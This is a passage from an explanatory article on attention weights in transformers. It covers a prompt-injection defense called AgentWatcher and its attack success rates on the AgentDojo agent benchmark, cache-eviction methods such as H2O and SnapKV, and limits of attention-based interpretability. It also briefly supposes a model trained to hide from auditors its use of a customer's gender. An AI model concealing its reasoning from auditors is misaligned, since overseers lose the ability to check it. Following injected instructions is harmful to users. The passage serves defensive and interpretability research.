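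On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools, attacks succeeded 22% of the time without a defense and at most 1% of the time with AgentWatcher. But they succeeded just as rarely when the second model read the whole text without using the weights. The weights helped more on some long texts. On long code files, one kind of attack succeeded 10% of the time when the second model read everything and 3% with AgentWatcher. A version that also averaged the weights, but divided the text into fixed pieces, did no better than reading everything. On government reports it did worse, with 18% of attacks succeeding instead of 6%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the hidden instruction in one piece.

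In most of these tests, the attention weights can't explain the agent's action because they come from a different model. Attention weights aren't available for closed models such as GPT-4o-mini, so Wang, Zou and colleagues run the text through Llama-3.1-8B and use its weights instead. They call the selected text "causally influential", but they measure how often attacks succeed, not whether deleting that text changes the action. That may be fine for a security tool, because the excerpts only have to include the attack often enough for the second model to catch it.

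### Discarding tokens with low weights

Weights are also useful for saving memory. To avoid storing every earlier token's key and value, methods such as H2O and SnapKV keep the tokens that have accumulated the most attention. Here the weight comes much closer to measuring what matters. If a head gives a token with value $v$ a weight of $w$, dropping the token changes the head's mix $m$ by

$$\Delta m=\frac{w}{1-w}\,(m-v)$$

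When $w$ is tiny, the change is tiny unless $v$ is very long. In the worked example with *not very good*, the weight on *good* is only 0.09, but its value vector is the longest. Dropping *good* moves the mix from (0.85, 0.42) to (0.73, 0.27).

The formula covers only the current step, but later steps also use the saved memory. A door code near the start of a document may receive almost no weight until someone asks for it. Dangal and Shakya warn that methods like H2O and SnapKV may discard tokens that still matter, though they didn't test discarding any. They found that inserting a comma at a clause boundary sometimes improved later predictions. This fits their view that tokens matter for what their vectors contain, but it doesn't show how often these methods discard something important.

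Even when discarding a token does no harm, the token may have influenced the output earlier. Once the model has begun its answer with *Le musée*, those words may be enough to keep it writing in French. The software could then discard the system prompt without changing the rest of the answer, but the prompt would still be why the answer was in French.

### When attention weights are enough

The best defense of talking about what a model attends to is that attention weights provide hypotheses with little compute. Zhou and colleagues estimate that testing every head by ablating it and generating full responses would take about 850 hours on one high-end processor, while a single run produces the weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* similarly recommends using pictures of attention to form ideas about a model and interventions to test them.

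If the developer only wants to know which instruction to edit first, they can reasonably start with "answer in French" if it has a high attention weight, ignoring the attention sink. They will see right away whether the edit changes the answer. Weights can also be enough without a follow-up test each time if someone has already compared them with ablations on the same model and similar texts, and if occasional mistakes are acceptable. Weights aren't enough for an auditor who must certify that a model didn't use a customer's gender, especially if the model's developer could have trained it to hide this.

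If researchers test only the words that received high attention weights, they can rule out those that had no effect, but they will miss influential words that received low weights. They should therefore also test a random sample of low-weight words to estimate how many influential ones they are missing.
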